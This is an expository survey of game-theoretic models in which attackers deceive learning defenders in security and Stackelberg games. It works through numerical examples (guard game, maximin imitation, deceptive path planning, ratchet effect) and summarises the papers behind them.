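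A version of the guard game shows why a sophisticated defender might let herself be fooled. All the attackers are weak, neither side sees the other's choice, and each attacker first announces a target. Suppose 70 percent of the attackers are simple liars, who always attack the target they didn't name, and the rest are sophisticated. The defender's best response is to guard the unnamed target every time. A sophisticated attacker expects this, so he names his real target and always succeeds. Even though every sophisticated attacker deceives her, the defender loses 0.3 on average, compared with 0.5 if nobody spoke.

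Suppose that only 30 percent of attackers are simple liars. If the sophisticated attackers all told the truth, the defender would guard the named target instead and catch them. They therefore have to lie just often enough to make the named and unnamed targets equally likely to be hit. She again loses 0.5, so the announcements don't help her.

Crawford finds the same pattern. When sophisticated players are common on both sides, the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages. When they are rare, sophisticated attackers send whatever message fools the most common kind of simple defender, and sophisticated defenders may be fooled too.

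*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019), a lecture, also uses this model to explain why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais on D-Day, although Calais was the better place to land if it was undefended. Suppose that sophisticated attackers were expected to do this. Anyone who instead signalled an attack on Calais would seem to be a simple attacker, and a sophisticated defender would respond to him as one. A sophisticated attacker could exploit that response by signalling Calais himself and winning at Normandy, the less valuable target. So there is no sensible equilibrium in which he attacks the more valuable one. Crawford warns that the real history was much more complicated.

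A true message can deceive too. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by the main road or by the much worse Huarong Road. His enemy Kongming waits on Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are meant to scare him off an empty road, so he takes Huarong Road and walks into the ambush.

Experiments suggest that people believe messages more than equilibrium theory predicts. In one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), which Crawford describes, a sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver wanted to match the true number, but the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 2 higher. In equilibrium, the receiver ignores the report and picks 3. The senders did exaggerate, but their reports still carried information, and the receivers trusted them more than they should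 have. The two players' interests weren't fully opposed, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how people respond to an enemy.

### Watching the attacker move and prepare

Every step an attacker takes is a signal to the defender, and a step in the wrong direction delays him. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who crosses a map towards one of two goals while the defender watches. With each step, she receives more defensive resources and must permanently assign them to one goal. He wants as few of them as possible to be at his real goal when he arrives.

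The favourite is the goal that the defender thought likelier at the start. In equilibrium, she backs the favourite at each step with a probability equal to the attacker's new progress towards it divided by the length of the step. If a step of length 4 brings him 3 units closer to the favourite than he has ever been, she backs it with probability 3/4. If he wanders off or retraces his path, she backs the other goal.

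Under this rule, an attacker heading for the favourite gains nothing by taking a roundabout route. Whichever way he goes, the expected resources he faces there equal the shortest distance from his start to that goal, just as if the defender had known his goal from the beginning. An attacker heading for the other goal can profit by starting along a route that could lead to either, because she then spends resources on the favourite.

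For this to work, attackers heading for the favourite must sometimes stay on the shared route too, or the defender would soon tell the two groups apart. In one example, the favourite has a probability of 0.6, and attackers heading for it follow the shared route to its end two-thirds of the time. That fraction is 0.4 divided by 0.6, just as the strong attacker's chance of hiding in the guard game was 0.2 divided by 0.8. The defender ends up with 15 units at the favourite when it is the real goal, but only 6 at the other goal when the attacker is heading there, for an average of 11.4. Against the same attackers, a defender who wrongly assumes that attackers never take misleading routes averages 11, only 0.4 less.

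Rostobaya and colleagues also tested two familiar tricks on randomly generated maps. The attacker either keeps both goals plausible for as long as possible, or heads openly for the wrong one and then turns. Both did worse than the equilibrium route, but staying ambiguous did better than heading for the wrong goal. Obstacles reduced the average value of deception because they often made the routes to the two goals split early.

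A false belief is useful to the attacker only if the defender acts on it, though earlier work on deceptive movement usually tried to make the observer's beliefs as wrong as possible. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a deceptive defender in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*. In their model, the defender can reinforce decoys to mislead an attacker about which asset is real, but she does so only when it improves her result.

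Sometimes each side spies on the other while both are still preparing. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024), each side prepares to go to one of two places and gets a report on the other's plan. The defender wins if both go to the same place, and otherwise the attacker wins. A side whose report is unfavourable changes its plan, and the fight happens only when both reports are favourable.

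Suppose the defender's reports are right three times in four and the attacker's two times in three. If both sides wait for a good report before fighting, the defender wins 60 percent of the fights. She would expect to win 75 percent if she forgot that the attacker had also waited for a good report.

The attacker can improve his odds by using decoys that replace the defender's true report with a false one. If the decoys work one time in three, her reports are right only half the time, which makes them useless, and his chance of winning rises from 40 to 67 percent. If the decoys worked more often than that, he would sometimes have to let her see his real plan, because otherwise she could do better by assuming the opposite of each report.

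He can also reach 67 percent without decoys if he has the initiative, meaning that he can start the fight as soon as his own report is favourable, whether or not she is ready. Decoys would then add nothing to his chances, because she can't act on her reports.

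## How can an attacker mislead a defender who learns from past attacks?

So far the defender has learned about the attacker mostly from his tools, movements and messages. She can also learn from his attacks. She tries one defence after another, seeing which target he picks each time, until she can work out what he wants. Then she commits to the best defence against an attacker of that type and keeps it.

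The attacker can mislead the defender while she is still testing coverages, even though he sees each one before he responds and so moves second every time. His early responses come before she commits to a final coverage, so he can choose them with that commitment in mind.

### Learning from trial defences

Suppose the guard's employer knows that a successful attack on B is worth 1 to the attacker, but doesn't know the value *v* of a successful attack on A. The attacker prefers A as long as *v*(1 − *a*) is larger than *a*, so he switches to B when A's coverage passes *v*/(1 + *v*). The employer can find this point by raising and lowering *a*, then use it to calculate *v*. Each test can halve the range in which the point might lie, so five tests narrow the range to a width of about 0.03.

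If the defender knows that the attacker is either strong or weak, one test is enough to tell her which, as long as he acts honestly. She covers target A with probability 0.6. A strong attacker will then choose A, which is worth 1.2 to him, and a weak one will choose B, which is worth 0.6 to him, compared with 0.4 for A.

Gan and colleagues introduced the guard game to show how this kind of learning fails. The strong attacker can hit B in the test, which lowers his payoff by 0.6 that night. The defender concludes that he is weak and changes her coverage from 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B to 1/2 on each. As before, this doubles both his gain and her loss from each later attack on A, to 3/2 and 1/2. His extra gain from the first of these attacks makes up for the 0.6 he gave up.

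In the poaching paper, Gan and colleagues call this imitative deception, meaning that the attacker always behaves as an attacker of another type would. In their example, the ranger could tell the two types of poacher apart by patrolling the first area three days in five and seeing where the poacher goes. But if a poacher of the first type responds as the second type would, his payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the ranger's falls from 1/2 to 0.

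### Why more evidence doesn't expose him

After the defender has settled on the half-and-half defence, the strong attacker hits A every time. A weak attacker might do the same, since both targets are then worth 1/2 to him. A weak attacker could therefore have done everything the strong attacker has done since the first test, so the defender can't tell them apart by observing more attacks. She would need other evidence, such as a look at the attacker's tools.

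A defender who expects every strong attacker to imitate a weak one can ignore the test and rely on her prior, as with the hidden tools. The learning methods that Gan and colleagues criticise treat the attacker's responses as truthful, so at *q* = 0.8 they leave her worse off than if she had never tested him.

In other games, a leader can lose far more by trusting the follower. One example in the poaching paper has two equally likely types of follower, one of which gains by imitating the other. A leader who believes what she learns from the follower's behaviour gets a payoff of ε, which can be as small as we like, while a leader who ignores it and always takes the same action averages 0.5.

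### Which lie is best?

The attacker doesn't have to choose between the truth and one ready-made disguise. He can behave as if A were worth any amount to him. Here are four possibilities for the strong attacker, whose true value for A is 3. In each case he keeps up the pretence after she has committed, and where the type he is imitating would be indifferent, he picks the target she would rather he attacked:

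| Pretended value of A | Coverage of A and B | Target he attacks | His true gain | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 3/4 and 1/4 | A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | A | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | A | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 | B | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The less the attacker seems to value target A, the less the defender protects it. Lowering his pretended value for A helps him until it reaches 1. Going below 1 hurts him, because the defender then expects him to attack target B and guards it heavily, and he has to attack B to keep up the pretence.

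If the attacker pretends that A is worth exactly 1, he is relying on a tie, since the defender minds an attack on A no more than one on B. He can avoid this by pretending that A is worth 1.02. She then covers A with probability 0.505 and would rather he attacked A than B, and he gains 1.485.

### The maximin theorem

The best lie in the table is to imitate an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. It leads her to her maximin strategy, the defence with the best guaranteed result. Gan and colleagues prove that in any security game of this kind, where each guard can protect any one target, an attacker who can imitate any type has an optimal deception that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. Nguyen and Xu (2019) prove the same theorem in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*.

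The defender's maximin strategy limits how much the attacker can gain by deceiving her. Whatever type she believes she faces, she can commit to that strategy and get at least her maximin payoff, so she will never choose a defence that she expects to give her less. She must therefore cover the target she expects him to attack with at least some minimum probability. In the guard game she can guarantee −1/2, which makes that minimum 1/2. The strong attacker can then expect at most 3/2, half of what A is worth to him.

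A maximin strategy can give every target its minimum protection at the same time. If the attacker can lead the defender to play this strategy, whichever target he likes best will have the least protection possible.

An attacker can mislead a defender who learns from his past attacks by pretending that whatever hurts her benefits him by the same amount. She then thinks the game is zero-sum and commits to a maximin strategy. If that strategy partly protects every target but fully protects none, all the targets are equally attractive to the type of attacker he is imitating, so he can attack the one he really prefers without revealing his true type.

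The defender gains nothing from her tests in this case, because she could have worked out the maximin strategy from her own payoffs before the first attack.

Nguyen and Xu give an example with three targets and one guard, in which the maximin strategy leaves one target open:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if guarded | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, if unguarded | −3 | −2 | 0 |
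| Attacker, if guarded | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Attacker, if unguarded | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3. All three targets are then worth 1/3 to the attacker. He breaks the tie in her favour by attacking target 3, which also gives her 1/3. Her maximin strategy is to cover the targets with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which guarantees her at least −1/3. If he gets her to play this strategy, he attacks target 3, which is uncovered, and gets 1, while she gets 0.

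The defender does better here than her guaranteed payoff, because a loss at target 3 hardly matters to her. The attacker would rather get her to leave target 1 unguarded, which would be worth 2 to him, but she would lose 3 there, and no belief about his type would make her accept that.

In this example, an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's would get 0 from target 3 and 1/3 from each of the others, so he would not attack target 3. The real attacker therefore has to adjust his disguise by pretending that target 3, when unguarded, is worth 1/3 to him.

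Gan and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for the case where the maximin strategy is fully mixed, meaning it covers every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Every optimal deception then leads the defender to this strategy, and one such deception is to imitate the exactly opposed type without any adjustment. The attacker therefore does just as well if the defender has ruled out every other false type. They consider the condition mild because few defenders would leave a target unprotected, and few have enough guards to protect one completely.

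Nguyen and Xu point out that an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's gains nothing by imitating another attacker. This applies to the weak attacker in the guard game. If the defender mistook him for a strong attacker, he would gain 3/4 by attacking B. But to keep looking strong he would have to attack A, where he would gain only 1/4, less than the 1/2 he gets by being honest.

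### The price of staying in character

Both theorems leave out what the attacker gives up during the tests. Gan and colleagues justify this by assuming that the defender learns quickly and then uses what she has learned for a long time. This is reasonable in the guard game, because the attacker loses 0.6 in each test and gains an extra 0.75 from each later attack. But if she tested him for a year and used the result for a week, he would do better to be honest.

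To keep the model simple, Gan and colleagues also assume that the attacker never drops the disguise. At the maximin strategy he loses nothing by keeping it, since the target he attacks is the one he really wants. But an attacker who is willing to be found out might choose a different lie. Suppose the strong attacker pretends that A is worth only 1/9 to him. The defender covers A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, and he gets only 0.1 from each attack on B while he keeps up the pretence. If he then attacks A, he expects to gain 2.7. He can do this only once, because the defender learns from the attack that he has been lying. The theorem therefore describes an attacker who wants steady gains from his deception rather than one large gain.

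### When the attacker can lie only a little

A defender often knows something about the attacker's values, which limits the types he can plausibly imitate. If she is sure that A is worth at least 2 to anyone who would break in, the strong attacker's best remaining lie is the one in the second row of the table. He then gains 1 instead of 3/2, which is still more than the 3/4 he gets by being honest.

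Nguyen and Xu study two limits of this kind. In one, each payoff the attacker pretends to have must lie in a given range. In the other, he can misrepresent only a certain number of targets. If he can still imitate an exactly opposed attacker, that remains his best lie. If not, he can find, for each target, the permitted lie that leaves it least protected while keeping it the target he would be expected to attack. He then compares the results and picks the target that is really worth most to him. Nguyen and Xu's program does this for 160 targets in under eight minutes.

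In tests on random games, with each result averaged over 250 games, lying raised the attacker's payoff and lowered the defender's. This held even when the attacker could shift each payoff only within a range one unit wide, on a scale where rewards ran from 1 to 10. A range of two units helped him more. Being able to lie about more targets also helped, though each added target tended to matter less than the one before.

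Gan and colleagues got a more reassuring result in their own random games. They gave the attacker a fixed list of types, usually 100, and found that a defender who believed what she learned did almost as well as one who used the best available countermeasure. The gap became large when they added the type whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether the defender would find that type believable, and she easily could, because it is simply an attacker who wants whatever hurts her most.

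### Which outcomes can a follower bring about?

The maximin theorem doesn't hold in every Stackelberg game. Nguyen and Xu show this with a couple choosing between an opera and a basketball game. Both get 0 if they go to different places. If they meet at the opera, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If they meet at the basketball game, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to the opera and he gets 1. If he behaves as if he would go to the basketball game whatever she did, she commits to the basketball game and he gets 2. If he instead pretended that his interests were exactly opposed to hers, she would play her maximin strategy and he would get only 4/3.

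At any one target in a security game, protection that helps the defender hurts the attacker, so the attacker wants to make the defender's payoff there as low as possible. In the couple's game, both players want to meet, so the follower has no reason to push the leader's payoff down to the minimum she can guarantee herself.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows which outcomes a deceptive follower can produce in general. The follower can make a leader strategy and a response to it look like the equilibrium of the game if and only if the pair gives the leader at least her maximin payoff, which is the most she can guarantee herself. The follower can therefore make the couple's meeting at the basketball game look like the equilibrium, since it gives the leader 1 and her maximin payoff is only 2/3.

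One half of the proof repeats the floor argument that a leader who can guarantee some payoff won't accept less. In the other half, the follower gives the desired response to the desired strategy and answers every other strategy in the way that hurts the leader most, so she has no reason to choose anything else. This resembles the threats that Harrenstein and colleagues studied, except that here the follower disguises the threat as his ordinary preferences.

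Real preferences produce an orderly pattern of responses. If a follower would go to the opera against each of two mixed strategies, he would also go to the opera against any blend of the two. Pure spite may break this pattern, and a leader who noticed would know that the follower was lying. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always find, and quickly compute, a set of false payoffs that produces the outcome he wants and keeps the pattern intact.

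The gain has no upper limit. In this version of one of their examples, the leader picks the row and her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.01 |

The leader gets something only if the follower plays left. An honest follower plays left as long as she plays bottom at least 1 percent of the time, because right is worth only 0.01 to him. She therefore plays top 99 percent of the time and gets 0.99, while he gets 0.01. If he instead acts as if right were worth 0.99 to him, she has to play bottom 99 percent of the time to get him to play left. He then gets 0.99 and she gets 0.01.

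If he went further and pretended that right was worth 1, all her strategies would give her the same payoff of 0, so he couldn't count on her choosing bottom. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) recommends that a follower plan for the worst when the leader has such ties, because a leader who is still learning may not settle on one of several equally good actions. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can usually avoid these ties. If the leader has a single best action against each of his responses, he can find a lie that leaves her with only one best commitment and gets him as close as he likes to his highest possible gain.

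### A lie that helps both sides

Deception isn't always bad for the leader. Gan and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Leader defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the example, an honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both get −2. Suppose the follower instead pretends that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to him rather than −1. The leader then believes that he will cooperate if she does. She commits to cooperating, he cooperates to maintain the pretense, and both get −1.

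This works if the leader has to commit to a single action. If she can randomise, the lie makes mutual cooperation seem too valuable to him. She could get him to cooperate by cooperating only half the time, so she would average −1/2 and he would really get −2, no better than before. He should instead pretend that mutual cooperation is worth 0 to him. Then she must commit to always cooperating to keep him from defecting, and both get −1.

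The follower's problem in this game is that nobody believes he will cooperate. By consistently imitating someone who likes cooperating, he in effect commits to cooperating, which he couldn't otherwise do.

In a security game, a defender can't benefit in this way from the lie that leads to her maximin strategy. If she had known the attacker's true type, she could have chosen that strategy anyway, and he would have attacked the same target, giving her the same payoff.

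### An attacker who must learn how to lie

To pick the best lie, the attacker needs to know what the defender values. In the guard game, he can't tell where to stop in the table unless he knows that she minds losing A and losing B equally. A defender might therefore hope that keeping her values secret protects her.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that a follower can find his best lie even if he starts out knowing nothing about the leader's payoffs. He approaches her under a series of false identities, each with different pretended payoffs, and sees how she commits against each one. They also prove that the number of identities he needs grows only moderately with the size of the game.

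The attacker learns about the defender's preferences from her commitments, because she always commits to what is best for her. If he pretends that he will make the same response whatever she does, her commitment shows which of her actions she likes best against that response. If he pretends to be willing to give either of two responses, her choice shows which outcome she prefers. He never learns her payoffs in full, but he learns enough to mislead her.

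The guard game has a simple version of this. When the type the attacker is imitating would be indifferent between A and B, the defender slightly reduces coverage of the target she would rather have him attack. He first pretends that A is worth 1.5 to him, and she reduces coverage of A. He then tries 0.75, and she reduces coverage of B. At 1.125, she reduces coverage of A. The value at which she switches targets must therefore lie between 0.75 and 1.125, and his best pretended value is just above it. If he settles for 1.125, he gains 1.41, compared with 1.5 for an attacker who knew her payoffs from the start.

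This works only if the defender treats each identity as a new person and commits afresh against it. Chen and colleagues have in mind online platforms, where anyone can easily open several accounts and the platform adjusts its prices or recommendations to each one. A burglar would find it much harder to pose as three different burglars, each with a record of attacks long enough for the guard's employer to study. The proof also assumes that when the leader has several equally good commitments, the follower can check whether a particular one is among them. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where he can't.

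### When the defender keeps on learning

A defender may keep adjusting her coverage after every attack and never settle on a final one. If she uses a "no-regret" rule, then over a long period she does about as well, on average, as the best single action would have done in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) considers what a player can gain by committing to a plan against such a learner. That player gets at least what a Stackelberg leader would get, because the learner eventually plays the best response to any fixed plan.

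Suppose the strong attacker picks his target at random each night, choosing A with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.51, and the defender decides each night where to post the guard. She learns that B is the more likely target and eventually guards it almost every night. He then gains about 1.47 per night, close to the 3/2 that imitation brings him, and she loses 0.49. Against a learner who uses some no-regret rules, the other player can gain even more by varying the plan over time. When the payoffs are common knowledge, a stricter kind of rule prevents this extra gain by requiring that the learner could not have done better by replacing one of her actions with another every time she used it.

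*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to test a worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the game and about how the defender learns. The defender protects a network in which the state of one node affects others, and she improves her defence by trial and error. The attacker significantly outperformed a defender who did not account for his knowledge.

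In all these models, one side plans ahead and the other learns without suspecting anything. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when both plan ahead. Each player chooses a complete method for playing a long series of rounds, and neither can gain by switching to another. One player knows which game they are playing, while the other has only a clue that may be wrong.

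There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets as much as if he had led with full knowledge. But in some games, no equilibrium gives the other player as much as she would get by leading with full knowledge, however long they play and even if she has an almost perfect clue about which game they are playing. The proof uses two equally likely games in which her payoffs are the same, so she can't use them to tell the games apart. If she knew which game it was, she would lead differently in each. In both games, the informed player prefers what she would do in the first, so he always behaves as if they were playing the first.

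In some equilibria the defender learns which game she is playing, but this doesn't help her. If her method used that knowledge against the attacker, he would have chosen a method that kept her from learning it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that she can get the full value of leading if her information comes from an outside source that grows more accurate over time, because the attacker can't withhold it.

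## Does the order of moves still matter when the game is repeated?

In most repeated contests, each attack does damage, and the defender learns something from it that she can use to choose her next defence. Even if she commits first in every round, she makes her second commitment after the attacker's first attack. The attacker can ignore what he loses by lying in the less common case where she tests him briefly and then keeps the same defence for years.

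### What a lie costs and what it earns

Suppose the guard game lasts two nights, with the same attacker on both. After the first attack, the defender revises *q*, her estimate of the probability that he is strong, and chooses a new coverage.

On the second night, attackers have no reason to pretend because no later defence depends on what they do, so each picks the target worth most to him. As before, a strong attacker gains 3/2 instead of 3/4 if the defender believes he is weak, and a weak attacker gains 3/4 instead of 1/2 if the defender believes he is strong.

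These figures determine how much each type will give up on the first night. If A's coverage is *a*, a strong attacker who goes to B instead of A loses 3(1 − *a*) − *a*, or 3 − 4*a*. He gains 3/4 on the second night, so lying is worthwhile whenever *a* is above 9/16. A weak attacker who goes to A instead of B loses 2*a* − 1 and could gain 1/4 on the second night, so lying is worthwhile for him whenever *a* is below 5/8.

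Since 9/16 is less than 5/8, at least one type has a reason to lie at any coverage between 1/2 and 3/4. Outside that range, both types prefer the same target. So the defender can't choose a first-night coverage that makes both types behave honestly and also lets her learn which one she faces.

So far the defender has believed what she saw. Now suppose she expects lies, neither side sees the other's choice in advance, and *q* is 0.4. In equilibrium, she covers A with probability 0.6 on the first night. A strong attacker goes to B with probability 3/8, even though he would gain 0.6 there that night and 1.2 at A. A weak attacker goes to A with probability 5/12, even though he would gain 0.4 there and 0.6 at B.

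An attack on A raises the defender's estimate to 0.5, and she covers A with probability 0.7 on the second night. An attack on B lowers her estimate to 0.3, and she covers both targets with equal probability. The strong attacker gets 2.1 in total whether he starts at A (1.2 + 0.9) or B (0.6 + 1.5). He would get 3 against a defender who never learned anything. The defender doesn't benefit from his lower payoff, because in this version of the game she loses 1/2 a night whatever she learns.

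### Simulations with more targets

In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) solved larger games of this kind by computer. The defender has fewer guards than targets. In each round, she and the attacker choose simultaneously, and then each sees what the other did. The attacker keeps the same type throughout, and each side tries to maximize its own total payoff over all rounds.

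The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After any sequence of moves that can occur, each side's plan for the remaining rounds is a best response to the other's, and the defender's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule and the attacker's strategy. She therefore allows for the chance that an earlier attack was a lie. When the attacker considers target *i*, he compares totals of the form

expected gain from attacking *i* now + best total from later rounds after an attack on *i*

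In the last round the second term disappears, and the program solves the game by backward induction from there.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium depends only on where the attacker has struck. The program can therefore ignore every past arrangement of guards, which makes the calculation much smaller. Even so, solving a game with three rounds and five targets took more than 24 minutes.

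Rewards were drawn at random between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1, and each result is an average over 220 games. An attack counted as deceptive if another target would have been worth more to the attacker in that round.

In games with two attacker types and two rounds, attackers lied most often when the defender was initially unsure of their type. If she is already almost certain, one misleading attack hardly changes her belief. Deception also became more common as the number of targets rose from 4 to 12, which gave attackers more ways to lie and more to gain from lying.

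Adding a third round made lying in the first round somewhat more common, because the attacker had longer to profit from it. It also moved the peak in lying towards cases where the defender already thought the attacker's true type likely, because he could now repeat the lie and had a better chance of changing her mind. An attacker who was honest in the first round of a three-round game very rarely began to lie in the second.

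With three types, the attacker's tendency to lie depended mostly on the probability the defender initially gave his true type, and less on how the defender divided the rest between the other two. Extra guards discouraged lying because, as their number approached the number of targets, every target became well protected and the attacker gained little from misleading the defender.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared three situations, using games with three rounds, five targets and two types:

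| Attacker | Defender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| always picks the best target for that round | assumes that he does | baseline |
| lies when it pays | still assumes that he doesn't | he gains a lot and she loses a lot |
| lies when it pays | allows for lies | his gain and her loss shrink drastically |

The defender updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule in all three rows. In the second row, she goes wrong because she assumes each attack is a sincere choice. In the third, she allows for the possibility that an attack is meant to mislead her, and gives it less weight as evidence accordingly. She can do this without detecting any particular lie, and it gives the attacker less reason to lie.

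This is encouraging for defenders, but the simulated defender has a correct list of the possible types, their payoffs and their initial probabilities. The games are also short, and the program finds only one equilibrium, though a game may have several.

An attacker may do less harm while he is hiding his type. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models a hacker who works his way through a company's network towards its industrial machinery. A defender who learned from his behaviour pushed him to act more cautiously, which reduced the losses. But if she waited for the final stage, when he was ready to attack, her response usually came too late.

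### Committing first in every round

Nguyen and colleagues also considered rounds in which the defender commits first and the attacker sees her coverage. For games with two targets, two types and one guard, they state that an equilibrium exists in which the attacker never deceives and always attacks his best target for that round. The theorem requires that the defender doesn't randomise over which coverage to commit to, that stopping an attack strictly benefits her and hurts him, and that a successful attack does the opposite.

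They call the result preliminary and suggest that it gives some support to earlier work in which attackers never plan ahead. The result covers only the smallest interesting game, and other equilibria might still involve deception. They leave open whether larger games of this kind have an exact equilibrium, because the defender can choose from infinitely many coverages.

The theorem is consistent with Gan and colleagues' finding that an attacker can lead a learning defender to her maximin strategy. They assume that the defender treats his attacks as honest, and they don't count what he gives up during the tests. In the repeated game, she knows that he may lie, and each lie lowers his payoff in the round when he tells it.

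The guard game gives a different reason for caution. Suppose it lasts two nights, *q* is 0.8, and the defender commits visibly to a new coverage each night. If she starts with coverage of 3/4 at A, a strong attacker loses nothing by going to B, and in equilibrium he does so with probability 1/4. Her expected losses are 0.45 on the first night and 0.35 on the second, or 0.80 in total.

She does better to start with A's coverage just below 0.6. A strong attacker then goes to A, where he gains 1.2 instead of the 0.6 he would gain at B. A weak attacker would gain 0.6 at B and only 0.4 at A, but he goes to A too. If either hit B, she would become unsure of his type and lower A's coverage on the second night from 0.75 to 0.55. The weak attacker would then lose as much as he had gained on the first night, and the strong one would gain no more than he had given up. Her total loss is now 0.75.

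In this equilibrium the weak attacker does deceive the defender, by taking the worse target to avoid standing out. The guard game doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because a failed attack is worth 0 to both sides. But a penalty of 0.01 for a captured attacker and a reward of 0.01 for the defender would meet them and barely change these numbers. The theorem seems to be wrong about that modified game, so a defender shouldn't rely on it.

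If the defender could not see the first attack, she would cover A with probability 3/4 on both nights and lose 0.70. She loses 0.05 more when she can see it, because the attackers then change their behaviour to keep her from learning from it.

### The ratchet effect

Economists met the same problem in central planning. A factory that produces more this year earns a bigger reward but can expect a harder target next year, so its managers have a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described this way of setting targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning.

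Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who can't promise in advance how she will use what she learns. In a small example based on their model, the planner pays a firm 1 for each unit it makes, minus a fixed charge. Making *y* units costs an unproductive firm *y*²/2 and a productive one *y*²/4. The unproductive firm does best by making 1 unit, which earns it 1/2 before the charge, and the productive firm by making 2 units, which earns it 1. A planner who knows which firm she faces sets the charge equal to its earnings, leaving it with nothing.

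In the first year, a productive firm can pass for unproductive by making only 1 unit. It then earns 3/4 before the charge instead of 1, so hiding costs it 1/4. If the planner is convinced, she sets the next year's charge at 1/2. The firm then makes 2 units, earns 1 before the charge and keeps 1/2.

A planner who expects this is harder to convince. Freixas and colleagues find that the productive firm always hides if hiding is profitable even when it doesn't change the planner's beliefs, and never hides if hiding would be unprofitable even when it convinced her completely. In between, it hides with some probability, like the strong attacker who sometimes smuggled in his equipment. The unproductive firm has no reason to pretend, because the planner leaves it no profit in the second year whatever she believes. In this respect planning is simpler than the guard game, where each type wants the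 defender to mistake him for the other.

The planner can make hiding more expensive by paying a larger bonus per unit in the first year than she would if there were no second year. The defender who started with less protection at A did something similar, because a strong attacker then gave up more by detouring to B.

This doesn't always reveal which type an agent is. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a two-year relationship in which the agent's effort is also hidden, and found that no first-year scheme leads every type to reveal its ability. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, by Gerardi and Maestri, models a firm that employs a worker whose productivity it doesn't know. When both are very patient, the outcome depends on how likely the worker is to be productive. If a productive worker is unlikely, the firm offers everyone the same contract and never learns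 the worker's productivity. If one is likely, it fires the unproductive worker at the start.

Freixas and colleagues point out that the planner would always prefer to commit to a way of revising the scheme, because she could at least promise to do what she would have done anyway. They suggest several reasons why planners seldom do: people may not believe the promise, a successor may ignore it, and a plan that covers all the information she might receive would take a lot of work to write. A security agency faces the same difficulties, and would also have to explain why it was ignoring evidence about an attacker.

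Even a player who can firmly commit to a strategy may not benefit from learning about the opponent. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer. The buyer values it at 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability. The best single price is 96, which brings in 32 per round on average. If the seller tries to earn more by starting high and lowering the price after a refusal, a buyer who expects this will refuse prices he would otherwise have paid. When both sides are equally patient, no pricing rule that responds to the buyer's choices earns more than charging 96 every time.

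Albert and colleagues also show that pricing is unusual. In randomly generated games with many types of follower, a leader can almost always gain from learning if she commits in advance to how she will use what she learns, even when the follower plans as far ahead as she does.

### Impatient attackers and slow defenders

An attacker who lies now to gain later has less reason to lie if the gain comes much later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this to protect a leader who is still learning. They assume that the follower values a payoff in each round at γ times the same payoff one round earlier, where γ is between 0 and 1. He may be impatient or doubt that he will still be playing.

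Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the defender waits *D* rounds before letting an attack influence her coverage. Today's attack can then affect only the payoffs from *D* rounds ahead onwards. Their total value to the attacker today is at most

γ^*D* / (1 − γ)

He will never give up more than this to mislead her. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 when she reacts in the next round, about 1.2 when she waits 20 rounds, and 0.018 when she waits 60. She still can't trust his attacks completely, because he may lie when two targets are worth almost the same to him, so her learning method has to tolerate small errors.

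How long the defender must wait before reacting depends on how much the attacker loses by lying. In the guard game, suppose one visit to B would permanently convince the defender that a strong attacker is weak. His gain would then rise by 3/4 in every round after she reacts. If A's coverage is 0.74, the visit lowers his payoff by 0.04, and at γ = 0.9 she has to wait 50 rounds to make the lie unprofitable. If A's coverage is 0.6, the visit lowers his payoff by 0.6, and 24 rounds are enough.

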